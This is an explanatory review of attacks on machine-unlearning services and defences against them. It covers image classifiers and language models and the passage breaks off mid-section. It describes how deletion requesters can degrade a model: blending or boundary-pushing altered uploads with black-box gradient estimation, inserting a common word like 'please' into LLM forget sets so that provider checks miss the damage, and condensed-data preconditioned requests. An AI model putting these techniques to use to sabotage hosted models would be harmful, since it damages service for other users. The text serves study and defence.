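# Machine unlearning as a service: what a user who requests deletion can and cannot do to the server

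## How an unlearning service works and who holds which data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. The demand for it comes largely from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation obliges businesses to erase a person's data "without undue delay", and California has a comparable statute. Erasing a file from a database is not enough, because a model trained on the file can still leak information about it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes two ways this happens. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion reconstructs what a class of training examples looked like. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the cloud storage application Ever delete both its users' data and the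 models it had trained on that data (Hu, Wang and colleagues, *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, 2023).

Many models run as hosted services, in which one company operates the model and customers send inputs and get predictions back. An unlearning service would also accept deletion requests, and the host would respond to each one by updating the model. Such services are still proposals. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites DataRobot's and H2O.ai's commercial platforms in support of the idea, but the feature it names is model versioning, which lets a company keep and swap successive versions of a model and provides only some of what unlearning would need.

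For example, a company might train an image classifier on 40,000 photographs from many people to recognize ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. It then hands the model to a hosting company, which sells access. A contributor is a user whose data helped train the model and who may request its deletion. In this example, one contributor supplied 400 photographs of airplanes and now wants to opt out. The training set is all 40,000 photographs. The forget set is the data the contributor asks the host to remove, here the 400 airplane photographs, and the retain set is the other 39,600, which should keep their influence on the model. These sizes match one of the setups Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset.

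### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that training without the forget set could have produced. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same photographs produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) therefore requires that training on everything and then unlearning yield the same distribution of models as training without the forget set. Nobody can tell from the parameters alone whether the airplanes have been unlearned, so any assurance has to come from the procedure used.

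The straightforward procedure is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set. This requires every retained photograph and about as much computing time as the original training. That may be tolerable for a small classifier. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Hu and colleagues cite a training time of 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation that retraining requires. The company splits the training set into shards, trains one model on each in isolation, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each photograph is in only one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only one model. Within a shard, the company adds the data slice by slice and saves the model's parameters before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last state saved before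 the photograph was added. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the team measured speed-ups of 4.63 times on the Purchase dataset (8 deletions) and 2.45 times on the SVHN dataset (18 deletions), while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though the team recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting from an already trained model.

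SISA saves computing time but not storage, because whoever runs it must keep the training data, the saved states and an index of where each record is. The time saved depends on how the records are divided among shards. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues calculated in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) that with 20 shards, changes to as few as 150 scattered points are enough to affect every shard. Deleting the contributor's 400 airplane photographs, if they were spread at random, would therefore require retraining all 20 models. The company can preserve the saving by putting each person's photographs in a single shard, but it must then record at training time who contributed what.

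### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning edits the trained model's parameters to imitate retraining with less computation. Warnecke and colleagues call a method ε-certified if, for any set of possible models, the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in that set differ by a factor of at most e^ε. They prove this guarantee, and a slightly looser one, for models with a strongly convex loss and therefore a single best solution, such as logistic regression. They state that deep neural networks get no such guarantee, but Hu and colleagues still describe the same method as certified when they run it on deep image classifiers.

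Gradient ascent is the simplest approximate method. Ordinary training lowers a model's error (its loss) by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent reverses the step for the forget set and so raises the error there:

θ ← θ + η · g

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and g for the average gradient of the loss over a batch of photographs from the forget set. In the pseudocode in *UNO* (2025), the loop uses only the forget set, so a host could run it on the 400 airplanes alone. The rule does nothing to protect what the model learned from the other photographs, so some versions add a repair stage. The version in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes two passes of ascent over the forget set and then switches to ordinary training on the retain set, so the host needs the retain set again.

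Researchers dispute whether ascent really unlearns. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of 100 unlearned classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model about where it was or broke it. They attribute this to the similarity between the forget and retain sets. A classifier retrained without the contributor's 400 airplane pictures will still recognise most of them, because it has trained on thousands of other airplanes, so driving up the error on those 400 moves the model away from the retrained one. For a forget set of n examples drawn at random, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten data differs from its accuracy on fresh data by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). For 400 photographs and a gap of ten percentage points, that is less than one in a thousand.

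By contrast, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single ascent step of carefully chosen size succeeds for linear predictors and small two-layer networks. This conflicts less with the finding of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues than it appears to, because success depends heavily on the step size and on when to stop, and they found no reliable way to set either in advance for deep networks.

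To unlearn by relabelling, Graves and colleagues give the forget set randomly chosen wrong labels and then train the network a little further on the whole modified dataset, including the retained data. Hu and colleagues train only on the relabelled uploads, so the host needs no other data, but they acknowledge that traces of the deleted images can remain in the parameters. (They call this "fine-tuning", a name that other papers use for further training on the retain set.) Graves and colleagues also propose a method that requires the company to keep a training log instead of the photographs. The log records which batches contained which records and how each batch changed the parameters, so the company can later subtract the changes made by batches that contained the deleted data. The result differs from retraining because later training steps built on the subtracted changes.

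The update of Warnecke and colleagues overwrites a sample with a substitute:

θ′ = θ − τ · ( Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ) )

Here z stands for the original samples, z̃ for their replacements, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss, and τ for a small constant that sets the size of the change. The first sum gives an ordinary training step on the replacements. The second gives a gradient-ascent step on the originals, because its two minus signs cancel. If there are no replacements, only the second step remains. Warnecke and colleagues intended the formula for corrections, such as replacing a credit card number accidentally included in a collection of emails with a value the operator chooses. Hu and colleagues use it for deletion by replacing each uploaded image with random noise.

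For this first-order version, the host needs only the uploaded samples and their substitutes. A second-order version replaces τ with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. τ then no longer has to be tuned, but computing the Hessian requires training data at least once. For a small model, the operator can compute the matrix in advance and store it.

According to *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025), nearly all current methods assume access to some or all of the remaining data. The paper gives a way to estimate the Hessian for linear classifiers from the forget set alone. *POUR* (2025) also treats having a forget set but no retain set as the realistic case. A host without a retain set cannot retrain or use SISA. It can still use plain gradient ascent, upload-only relabelling and the first-order overwrite, which all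 compute the change to the model from whatever the contributor sends in.

### Who holds what

Hu and colleagues distinguish the model provider, which trained the model and had the training data, from the server, which runs the model for customers and carries out deletion requests. They assume that the training data never reach the server, for privacy and regulatory reasons.

| Party | Data held | Access to the model | Part in a deletion |
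|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The whole training set | White-box, until it hands control to the server | Agrees the unlearning method with the server in advance |
| Server | A test set, plus whatever contributors upload | White-box | Runs the agreed method |
| Contributor | Only their own samples | Black-box | Uploads the samples to delete |

White-box access is full access to a model's parameters and gradients. Black-box access is the ability to query the model and see its outputs; here the contributor submits a photograph and gets back a probability for each of the ten classes. The server can use the test set to measure accuracy after a deletion, overall or for each class, but not to find out what the contributor's airplane photographs looked like when the model was trained on them.

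This division is an assumption that not all work shares. Bourtoule and colleagues instead assume a single honest organisation, such as a company or a hospital, that collects the data, trains the model and answers deletion requests. Such an organisation can use every method above and can compare an incoming sample with its own copy.

### Roles, requests and aims

In their survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) sort participants into those who contribute training data, those who request deletions and those who query the model. One person, such as the contributor in the running case, may well hold all three roles, and Liu and colleagues observe that an attacker generally grows stronger with each one. A user contributes data before the model exists and requests deletion once it is running. They can query the model both before and after a deletion,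 so they can compare two versions of it.

What a requester can do to the server also depends on the form of the request. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, the user uploads the samples to be deleted. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Anchors to Supervision* that most methods for language models work the same way. They object that uploaded forget sets are hard to audit and may contain other people's data or material with a hidden purpose, and that users have to send sensitive files to the server a second time to have them forgotten.

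A request could instead identify a record by its number. SISA comes close to this, because the organisation has to locate the shard and slice that hold a user's record before it can retrain. The requester can then choose which records to delete but cannot control what they contain. This approach doesn't work if the server keeps no records.

Li and colleagues favour a third form, in which the user names a person or subject and adds a short description if the name is ambiguous. Their system questions the language model repeatedly about the target, keeps the associations that recur across its answers, and writes a forget set from them. In one of their tests, with gradient ascent as the unlearning method, the model's score on questions about the targets fell from 0.68 to 0.54, while its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 0.69 to 0.64. With this form of request, the user does not choose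 what goes into the forget set. The server has to decide which information belongs to the subject and whether this user has any right to have it removed.

A deletion request is altered if its samples differ from those used in training, and genuine if it names only data that was used in training. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) draws much the same distinction between "poisoned" and "clean" unlearning. A genuine request can still be malicious, because a user can prepare photographs with bad intent before contributing them and later ask for those same files to be deleted.

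An attacker's most obvious aim is to lower the model's accuracy. An honest deletion can also do this, so the effect of an attack has to be measured against a baseline. Hu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90 percent of dogs, and 88 percent after it unlearns a tenth of its dog pictures. If unlearning altered versions of the same pictures brings the figure down to 80 percent, the extra eight points are over-unlearning, which is the loss of accuracy beyond what removing the original data would have caused. By this definition a genuine request can never cause over-unlearning, however much damage it does, so harm from genuine requests has to be measured against something else, such as the model's accuracy before the deletion.

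Other attackers want errors on chosen inputs, such as a face recognition system that misidentifies one particular person but otherwise works normally. Some want to make the server do more computation. Liu and colleagues describe a slow-down attack on systems that apply fast approximate updates until a threshold forces a full retraining; the attacker plants training data that make the system reach the threshold sooner. Finally, some attackers want to learn about other people's data. Differences between the model's answers before and after a deletion can reveal whose record was deleted. An adaptive requester, who chooses each deletion after seeing how earlier ones changed the model, may be able to learn more over a series of requests.

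### Three views of the realistic attacker

Hu and colleagues argue that the request itself is dangerous, because a contributor with black-box access can upload altered copies of their data and make the server unlearn something it never learned. On a second view, the server will catch such copies, so a serious attacker has to plan before training. The attacker might contribute useful data to withdraw later, or harmful data whose effect stays hidden until a deletion exposes it. Liu and colleagues call attacks that need such preparation "preconditioned". On a third view, the requester can make only genuine deletions, which do limited harm unless the requester knows a great deal about the model and the rest of the data.

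Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much an outsider can learn about the model and the unlearning method, and what share of the data one user controls. It is also disputed whether the server has the training data and, if it doesn't, whether it can still recognise an altered sample. Another open question is whether exact retraining would remove the danger, or whether even a perfectly executed deletion can still reveal something about the people whose data remains.

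## The view that users can upload altered copies of their data

In Hu and colleagues' setup, the server never receives the training data, so it has nothing to check a deletion request against. If a contributor uploads altered samples, the server unlearns those instead of the originals.

This threat is hard to dismiss because the server has authorised the user, and privacy law gives the server a reason to comply quickly. A small difference between the upload and the original is not suspicious in itself, because converting a PNG file to JPEG also changes the pixels. The attacker does not have to plan ahead either, since a contributor can supply genuine photographs and decide to do harm only once the model is in service. Hu and colleagues add that an attacker might compromise an honest contributor instead. They compare their threat with two earlier attacks, one that slows the server down and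 one that hides poisoned data until a deletion, and say that both required access to the training set and the model's parameters.

### What the attacker has and what they must hide

The attacker has only their own training samples and the same black-box access as every other customer. They do not need to know which unlearning method the server runs, because the alterations Hu and colleagues propose do not depend on it.

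The upload has to pass a basic inspection, so Hu and colleagues set two stealth conditions. An altered image must be hard to tell from a normal one. The submitted label may also have to match the deployed model's prediction for that image, so that a server comparing the two finds no mismatch. Neither condition covers the state of the model after the deletion, which the server can also inspect.

The attack succeeds if it causes over-unlearning. Let α₁ be the model's test accuracy on the contributor's class after it unlearns the original samples, and α₂ its accuracy on that class after it unlearns the altered ones. Over-unlearning occurs if α₂ < α₁. In the earlier example of the dog classifier, α₁ is 88 percent and α₂ is 80 percent.

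The definition sets no minimum size, so even a difference of a tenth of a point counts. It also compares two deletions, but the server carries out only one of them. If the server's accuracy on dogs falls from 90 to 80 percent, those figures don't show that an honest request would have lowered it by only two points.

### Blending in another class

The simplest alteration mixes each photograph with a picture from another class:

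x′ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · x_b

Here x is the contributor's image, x_b is the other picture, and λ is the blending ratio, a number between 0 and 1. An airplane blended with a cat has some of the cat's features, and the attacker hopes that unlearning the mixture will make the model worse at recognising cats. The attacker submits each mixture with whatever label the model gives it. Blending requires no access to the model beyond that one query per image.

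Hu and colleagues use the ratio λ in two opposite senses. In their formula, a larger λ keeps more of the airplane. But when they vary the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, they write that a higher value embeds more of the other class and makes it easier to see, which is true only if the ratio is the cat's share. Their presentation slides repeat the formula with the weight on the original image, but the example uses 0.5, which means the same thing in both senses. The damage to the cat class grows with the ratio, which fits the second sense, so a ratio of 0.3 below means 30 percent cat.

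### Pushing samples to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its two most likely classes are tied. On one side of the boundary between airplanes and birds, the model classifies an image as an airplane, and on the other, as a bird. Hu and colleagues argue that images near the boundary are more informative to the model than typical ones, by analogy with entropy in information theory, where less predictable outcomes carry more information. Unlearning an image near the boundary should therefore remove more information from the model.

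A more concrete reason may be that samples near the decision boundary produce larger gradients. Classifiers usually train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for that class is p − 1. If the model classifies an airplane correctly with p = 0.99, the gradient has a size of 0.01. If the attacker moves that airplane to the boundary, where p is near 0.5, the size is about 0.5, fifty times as large. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used the first-order overwrite of Warnecke and colleagues, which adds up the gradients of the uploaded samples and multiplies them by a fixed constant. Boundary samples can therefore move the parameters much further than originals that the model classified with high confidence.

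Later work also places the damage near the boundary. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) use "over-unlearning" more broadly, for any collateral damage to data close to the forget set, including from honest requests. To measure it, they shift each forgotten image slightly until it lies near the boundary, then compare the original and unlearned models' probabilities for the remaining classes. Their remedy, Spotter, penalises changes in those probabilities during unlearning. On CIFAR-10, it cut their measure of the damage to less than a twentieth of the baseline's.

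Spotter does not use the retained data, so a server without the training set could run it. However, Ha and colleagues designed it to erase whole classes, and they count it as successful when accuracy on the forgotten class falls to zero. If one contributor withdraws a tenth of the airplane images, the server's operator does not want accuracy on airplanes to fall to zero.

To find a suitable alteration, Hu and colleagues adapt the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard technique for making a classifier misread an image by changing it slightly. The attacker searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

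‖x − x′‖² + c · f(x′)

where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of log pᵢ(x′) − log pₜ(x′), −k )

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. In the second, pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and t is the attacker's target class. The value of f falls as the probability of class t rises relative to the highest probability among the other classes, and it stops falling once class t leads by k. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change.

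An attacker with the parameters could calculate the gradient of this objective directly. One with black-box access has to estimate it from queries:

gⱼ ≈ ( f(x′ + h·eⱼ) − f(x′) ) / h

The attacker raises the j-th colour value in the image by a small amount h (eⱼ is the vector that picks out that value), queries the model again, and measures the change in f. They then shift the value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat this for other values.

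Pushing-I submits the last altered version of the image that the model still classifies correctly, and Pushing-II submits the first version that it misclassifies. Hu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer Pushing-I, because both the image and its label then look normal. For each method, they compared 50 altered CIFAR-10 images with the originals. The average structural similarity index was about 0.97 for both methods, where 1 means identical.

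### What the altered requests did

Hu and colleagues tested the attacks on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and STL-10 has ten classes of larger pictures but only 5,000 training images. The main model was a small VGG network, an older design for image recognition, with six convolutional layers. The contributor withdrew either 10 or 50 percent of the training images in one class, which came to 400 or 2,000 airplanes on CIFAR-10 and 40 or 200 images on the other two datasets. The cap of 50 percent is a large share for a single user. The server overwrote each upload with random noise. The table gives the resulting test accuracy over all classes, in percent.

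| Dataset | Share of class withdrawn | Before | Honest deletion | Blending | Pushing-I | Pushing-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 79.8 | 79.3 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 79.8 | 78.7 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 51.1 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| STL-10 | 10% | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
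| STL-10 | 50% | 56.6 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 32.8 |

Accuracy on the contributor's own class fell far more than these averages show. On CIFAR-10, the model correctly classified 87.8 percent of test airplanes before any deletion, 81.7 percent after an honest deletion of 400 airplanes, and about 29.5 percent after either kind of pushing. With 2,000 airplanes, it correctly classified about 71 percent after an honest deletion and about 2 percent after pushing.

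Airplanes make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a 52-point loss of accuracy on airplanes lowers overall accuracy by 5.2 points. That is nearly all of the 5.8 points lost to Pushing-I with 400 uploads. With 2,000 uploads, airplanes account for only about seven of the 12.3 points lost, so accuracy on the other nine classes fell by an average of roughly six points each.

For the same reason, overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.6 points lower after Pushing-I than after an honest deletion. The contributor withdrew apples, which are one percent of that test set. Of the 71 test apples the model had originally got right, it still recognised 54 after an honest deletion of 200 apples, but only two after the attack.

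Hu and colleagues judged blending by its effect on the class it was meant to damage, and by that measure it mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, when they mixed cats into 400 airplanes, the cat class lost 0.7 points at a ratio of 0.3 and 1.4 points at 0.5. With 2,000 airplanes, it lost 2.8 and 8.1 points. Birds, horses and ships, each mixed in at a ratio of 0.3, lost only 0.1 or 0.2 points even with 2,000 uploads. On CIFAR-100 and STL-10, they saw no loss in the mixed-in class.

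Hu and colleagues conclude that blending works only on simple tasks, and the slides suggest that it does not move the decision boundary much. The overall CIFAR-10 figures, in an appendix, don't fit that explanation. Blending reduced overall accuracy as much as pushing did, and a loss of 1.4 points on one of the ten classes accounts for only 0.14 of the 6.1 points lost with 400 uploads. They do not break the rest down by class. An attacker who just wanted to damage the CIFAR-10 model could have done it by blending, without having to find the boundary.

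### Steering the errors towards a chosen class

Hu and colleagues also tried to control which mistakes the model would make, by pushing every airplane towards the "cat" region. Of the 878 test airplanes that the model had originally classified correctly, it classified five as cats after an honest deletion of 2,000 airplanes. After Pushing-I, it classified 378 as cats and only 26 as airplanes.

The control was far from complete. Pushing-II produced more ships (281) than cats (247). With 400 uploads, steering hardly worked. Pushing-I produced 25 cats and Pushing-II 20 (the paper's prose swaps these figures), while each produced well over a hundred birds and a similar number of ships. Steering also weakened this smaller attack. The model still recognised more than 500 of the test airplanes, compared with around 290 when the attacker did not aim at a particular class.

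On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues tried to make the model misclassify apples as sweet peppers. With 200 uploads, it mistook 41 test apples for peppers after Pushing-I and 45 after Pushing-II, compared with 13 after an honest deletion, so the attack increased an error the model already made.

### How well the results carry over

The classifiers were weak to begin with. The CIFAR-10 model scored 79.8 percent, well below the 95.3 percent that a standard pre-trained network reached in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025). The STL-10 model scored 96.3 percent on its training images but only 56.6 percent on new ones, so it had largely memorised a small training set. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted up to 30 percent of their training data at random and retrained, the loss of accuracy was negligible. This suggests that honest deletions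 do little harm to a good model, but they retrained on genuine data, so the result provides little evidence about approximate unlearning of pushed images.

Hu and colleagues suspect that better models are more vulnerable. With 400 uploads, the VGG network lost 5.7 points to Pushing-I, while a ResNet, which has a different design and was less accurate, lost only 2.5. But their test of deeper VGG networks suggests the opposite, since the deepest was the least accurate of the three and lost the most to Pushing-I, 7.7 points. A few small networks cannot settle the question. The weakness of these models does not fully explain the damage, though, because Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, caused much larger losses on stronger classifiers with requests optimised against the unlearning step itself.

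Choosing airplanes also favoured the attacker. With 400 images of birds, horses or ships instead, pushing lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 to 4.6 points. The tables give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so differences of half a point, such as those on CIFAR-100, mean little without the class-level results.

The choice of unlearning method matters more. Hu and colleagues repeated the pushing attacks on a server that unlearns by relabelling the uploads at random. With 400 airplane images, overall accuracy was 80.6 percent after an honest deletion and 79.8 percent after Pushing-I, the same as before the deletion. With 2,000, pushing lowered accuracy by about three points, compared with about twelve under the overwrite method. Hu and colleagues think the random labels disrupt the information the attacker has built into the images, and they call over-unlearning "very difficult"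 against this method. They object that relabelling can leave traces of the deleted data in the parameters, so a server that chose it would gain protection from altered uploads but give honest contributors a weaker deletion. The headline results are therefore specific to one update rule, and the experiments do not include plain gradient ascent.

Pushing may also require very many queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so one full gradient estimate takes 3,073 queries. For 400 images that comes to about 1.2 million queries per step, and the search takes many steps. STL-10 images have nine times as many values. The attacker can use fewer queries by updating only some of the values at each step, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many queries they used. A server could detect that one customer is sending thousands of almost identical pictures,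 or limit each customer's queries. Hu and colleagues mention that the attacker could instead train a substitute model and work out the alterations on that, but they chose queries to avoid needing a substitute.

### Checking the model and rolling back

Because the server has a test set, it could save the old parameters, run the deletion on a copy, test the copy class by class, and deploy it only if the results are acceptable. Customers would then never use a model that recognises only 29.5 percent of airplanes. With 1,000 test airplanes, chance moves the measured accuracy by a point or two, so a fall of 58 points would clearly not be noise. Checking only overall accuracy would be a much weaker test, as the apple example shows.

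The limit is hard to set because honest deletions also reduce accuracy, by about six points on airplanes when the contributor withdraws 400 and about 17 points when they withdraw 2,000. The server does not have the original images, so it cannot measure how much an honest version of the same request would have reduced accuracy. It could roughly estimate this by unlearning a similar number of its own test airplanes on a copy of the model and measuring accuracy on the rest. An attacker who guessed the limit could still stay below it by altering the images less or altering only some of them. The check would therefore cap the damage from each request but not prevent it, and small losses could add up over many requests.

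Rolling back also leaves the influence of the contributor's data in the model, and the contributor may have a legal right to its removal. The server could ask for the files again, switch to relabelling, or pass the request to the model provider, which has the training set and could remove the original images. If the provider has to retrain, the attacker has caused a large expense, but this is much less harmful than a model that no longer recognises airplanes.

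A server might instead accept the deletion and repair the model. Jasiorski and colleagues propose "healing", in which the operator keeps some images out of the original training as a reserve. When a user withdraws an image, the operator finds the most similar one in the reserve and trains the model on it. A pushed airplane still looks like an airplane, so a comparison of pixels would probably pick another airplane. But the model provider would have to give the server a reserve of real data, which the division between them was meant to avoid.

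Hu and colleagues discuss several defences but test none of them. They doubt that the server should store hashes of the training images, both because of privacy and because a harmless change of file format would make a genuine image fail the check. They also consider membership inference, which the server could use to check whether an upload was in the training set, but object that it takes a lot of computation, is often wrong, and works poorly on models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data. The last objection applies to their CIFAR-10 model, which scored 81.5 percent on training images and 79.8 percent on test images, but not to the STL-10 model, which had a gap of 40 percentage points.

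Hu and colleagues dismiss general anomaly detection because the server has no training data similar to the uploads. But the server does have a test set, and the attack relies on moving images to the edge between two classes, where, as they say, most training images do not lie. If 400 supposed training images all sit on that edge, the server can detect this from its model's probabilities. An attacker could avoid the pattern by pushing the images less far, but this would weaken the attack's effect. Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance while it is in service.

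### Common words in requests to language models

A test-set check works only if the test contains the inputs on which the model now fails. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, found a way to evade such a check for language models. The attacker supplies the text to forget but has no control over the unlearning method. Before submitting the text, the attacker rewrites about a third of its questions to include a common word, for example by starting them with "Please tell me". This doesn't require querying the model. In the main experiment, the added words made up 2.13 percent of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

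The attack exploits a known weakness of unlearning by further training. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that such methods teach the model to treat the text's wording as a signal to feign ignorance or make something up, rather than erasing the text. In their example, a model has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". If a user asks in one prompt who wrote it and where the Eiffel Tower is, the model fails on both questions. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of each token given everything before it, without distinguishing the book's title from the ordinary words around it. If "please" appears often enough in the forget set, it becomes part of the signal. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) addresses a related problem without an attacker, in which ordinary users' questions happen to contain words from the forget set.

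Ren and colleagues tested the attack on two open models, LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion). They trained the models on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors and books, then had them unlearn 5 or 10 percent of it. The test questions covered the retained fictional authors, real authors and general facts, each with and without the word "please". They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the reference answer it reproduced.

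They used three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained text. Negative preference optimisation is a variant of gradient ascent, and the "I don't know" method trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The table shows the scores after the models unlearned 10 percent of the data. The last column is for scope-aware unlearning, a remedy that Ren and colleagues propose.

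| Model and method | Plain questions, honest request | Plain questions, altered request | "Please" questions, honest request | "Please" questions, altered request | "Please" questions, altered request with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA, negative preference | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| LLaMA, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
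| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, negative preference | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

The model usually scored slightly better on plain questions after the altered request than after the honest one. A provider that tested only plain questions would therefore have no reason to roll back, while every customer who wrote "please" would get much worse answers. Adding polite questions to the test would expose this attack, but the provider would have to guess which word the attacker had chosen. Honest unlearning also lowered scores. LLaMA scored 0.940 on plain questions before any deletion, and an honest request to forget a tenth of the fictional data reduced that score by 22 to 42 percent, depending on the method. The attack was weaker with smaller requests. With negative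 preference optimisation on LLaMA, it lowered the score on "please" questions by 0.189 when the request covered 5 percent of the data.

Two defences borrowed from work on poisoned training data did poorly. Ren and colleagues tried discarding the parts of the request on which the model had the highest loss, but the rewritten questions read so naturally that the average score on "please" questions was still only 0.336 for LLaMA and 0.181 for Mistral. Training the model further on clean data raised LLaMA's score to 0.537 but also brought back some of the material the model was supposed to have forgotten.

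Scope-aware unlearning joins a prompt from the forget set to an ordinary one and trains the model to answer the ordinary part correctly. The provider does not need to know which word the attacker chose. On LLaMA, it restored the scores on "please" questions to at least the level after an honest request. On Mistral, it recovered only part of the loss with the two gradient-based methods. In some settings it also makes the model forget less. With gradient difference on LLaMA, the model's score on the material it was meant to forget rose from 0.008 to 0.199.

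A provider could also refuse to accept text from users. If the user supplied only a name and the system wrote its own forget set, as Li and colleagues suggest, an attacker would have no wording to change. But a user can still do damage by choosing which names to submit. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) picks people, brands or other entities whose internal representations in the model overlap with those of a different target, and asks the provider to remove them. The model then loses knowledge of the target, although the user never named it, and the provider's check of the named entities shows a successful deletion.

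## The view that an attacker must plan before training: useful data given in order to be withdrawn

An altered upload works only if the server cannot tell that it has changed. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the server can tell. The model provider computes a hash of every training sample, a short code derived from its contents, and gives the server a table of these hashes. The server never sees the training photographs, but it can hash each upload and refuse any whose hash is not in the table. A contributor can then withdraw only the exact samples they gave, so they have to prepare any harm before the model is trained.

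### The objections to altered requests

One of three gaps that Ma and colleagues see in earlier attacks is that a hash check would reject the altered samples. Hu and colleagues had considered such a check and doubted it. Ma and colleagues add that some unlearning methods need only the index of a record.

The second gap is that earlier attackers, according to Ma and colleagues, need white-box or black-box access to the model, and some must also know the unlearning method. This is a weak objection to the attack by Hu and colleagues, whose attacker needs only what an ordinary customer has. Even an attacker who designs requests for one unlearning method may not need to know exactly which version the server uses. Huang and colleagues designed requests of 20 images against one version of gradient ascent and submitted them to a server running another, and accuracy on the retained data still fell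 by about 90 percent. However, their attacker had white-box access to the model.

Ma and colleagues also object to the number of samples, citing the 2,000 airplanes that Hu and colleagues withdrew in their larger test. But withdrawing 400 airplanes in the smaller test had already severely damaged that class. The hash check is therefore the most serious of the three objections, and it applies only if the model provider has prepared a table.

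### Packing many images into a few

The attacker uses dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images that train a model nearly as well. Researchers developed it to reduce the computation needed for training. Ma and colleagues use the version from *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021), which condenses one class at a time.

To condense 5,000 airplanes into ten, the attacker starts with ten real airplane photographs and a neural network with random parameters. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. The attacker averages the features of a batch of real airplanes, averages those of the ten synthetic ones, and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to bring the two averages closer. They then draw a new random network and repeat the step, 20,000 times in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The quantity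 they minimise is

E ‖ (1/|T|) Σ φ(xᵢ) − (1/|S|) Σ φ(sⱼ) ‖²

Here T is the set of real images xᵢ, S is the set of synthetic images sⱼ, φ is the random network, and E is the average over many such networks. Both sets go through the same random crops and rotations.

Zhao and Bilen trained networks to 48.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 using ten condensed images per class, 0.2 percent of the dataset's size. Training on ten random photographs per class gave 26.0 percent, and training on the full dataset gave 84.8 percent. For 50 images per class, their procedure took less than 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card to match what an earlier method achieved in 15 hours. Because the procedure never uses the model under attack, Ma and colleagues can assume an attacker who knows neither that model nor the unlearning method.

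The attacker contributes the condensed images with correct labels, waits until the model is in service, and then asks the server to delete exactly those images, so the hashes in the request match those of the contributed data. Ma and colleagues reason that the model will depend on such informative images and will perform much worse after unlearning them.

### Getting past the checks on training data

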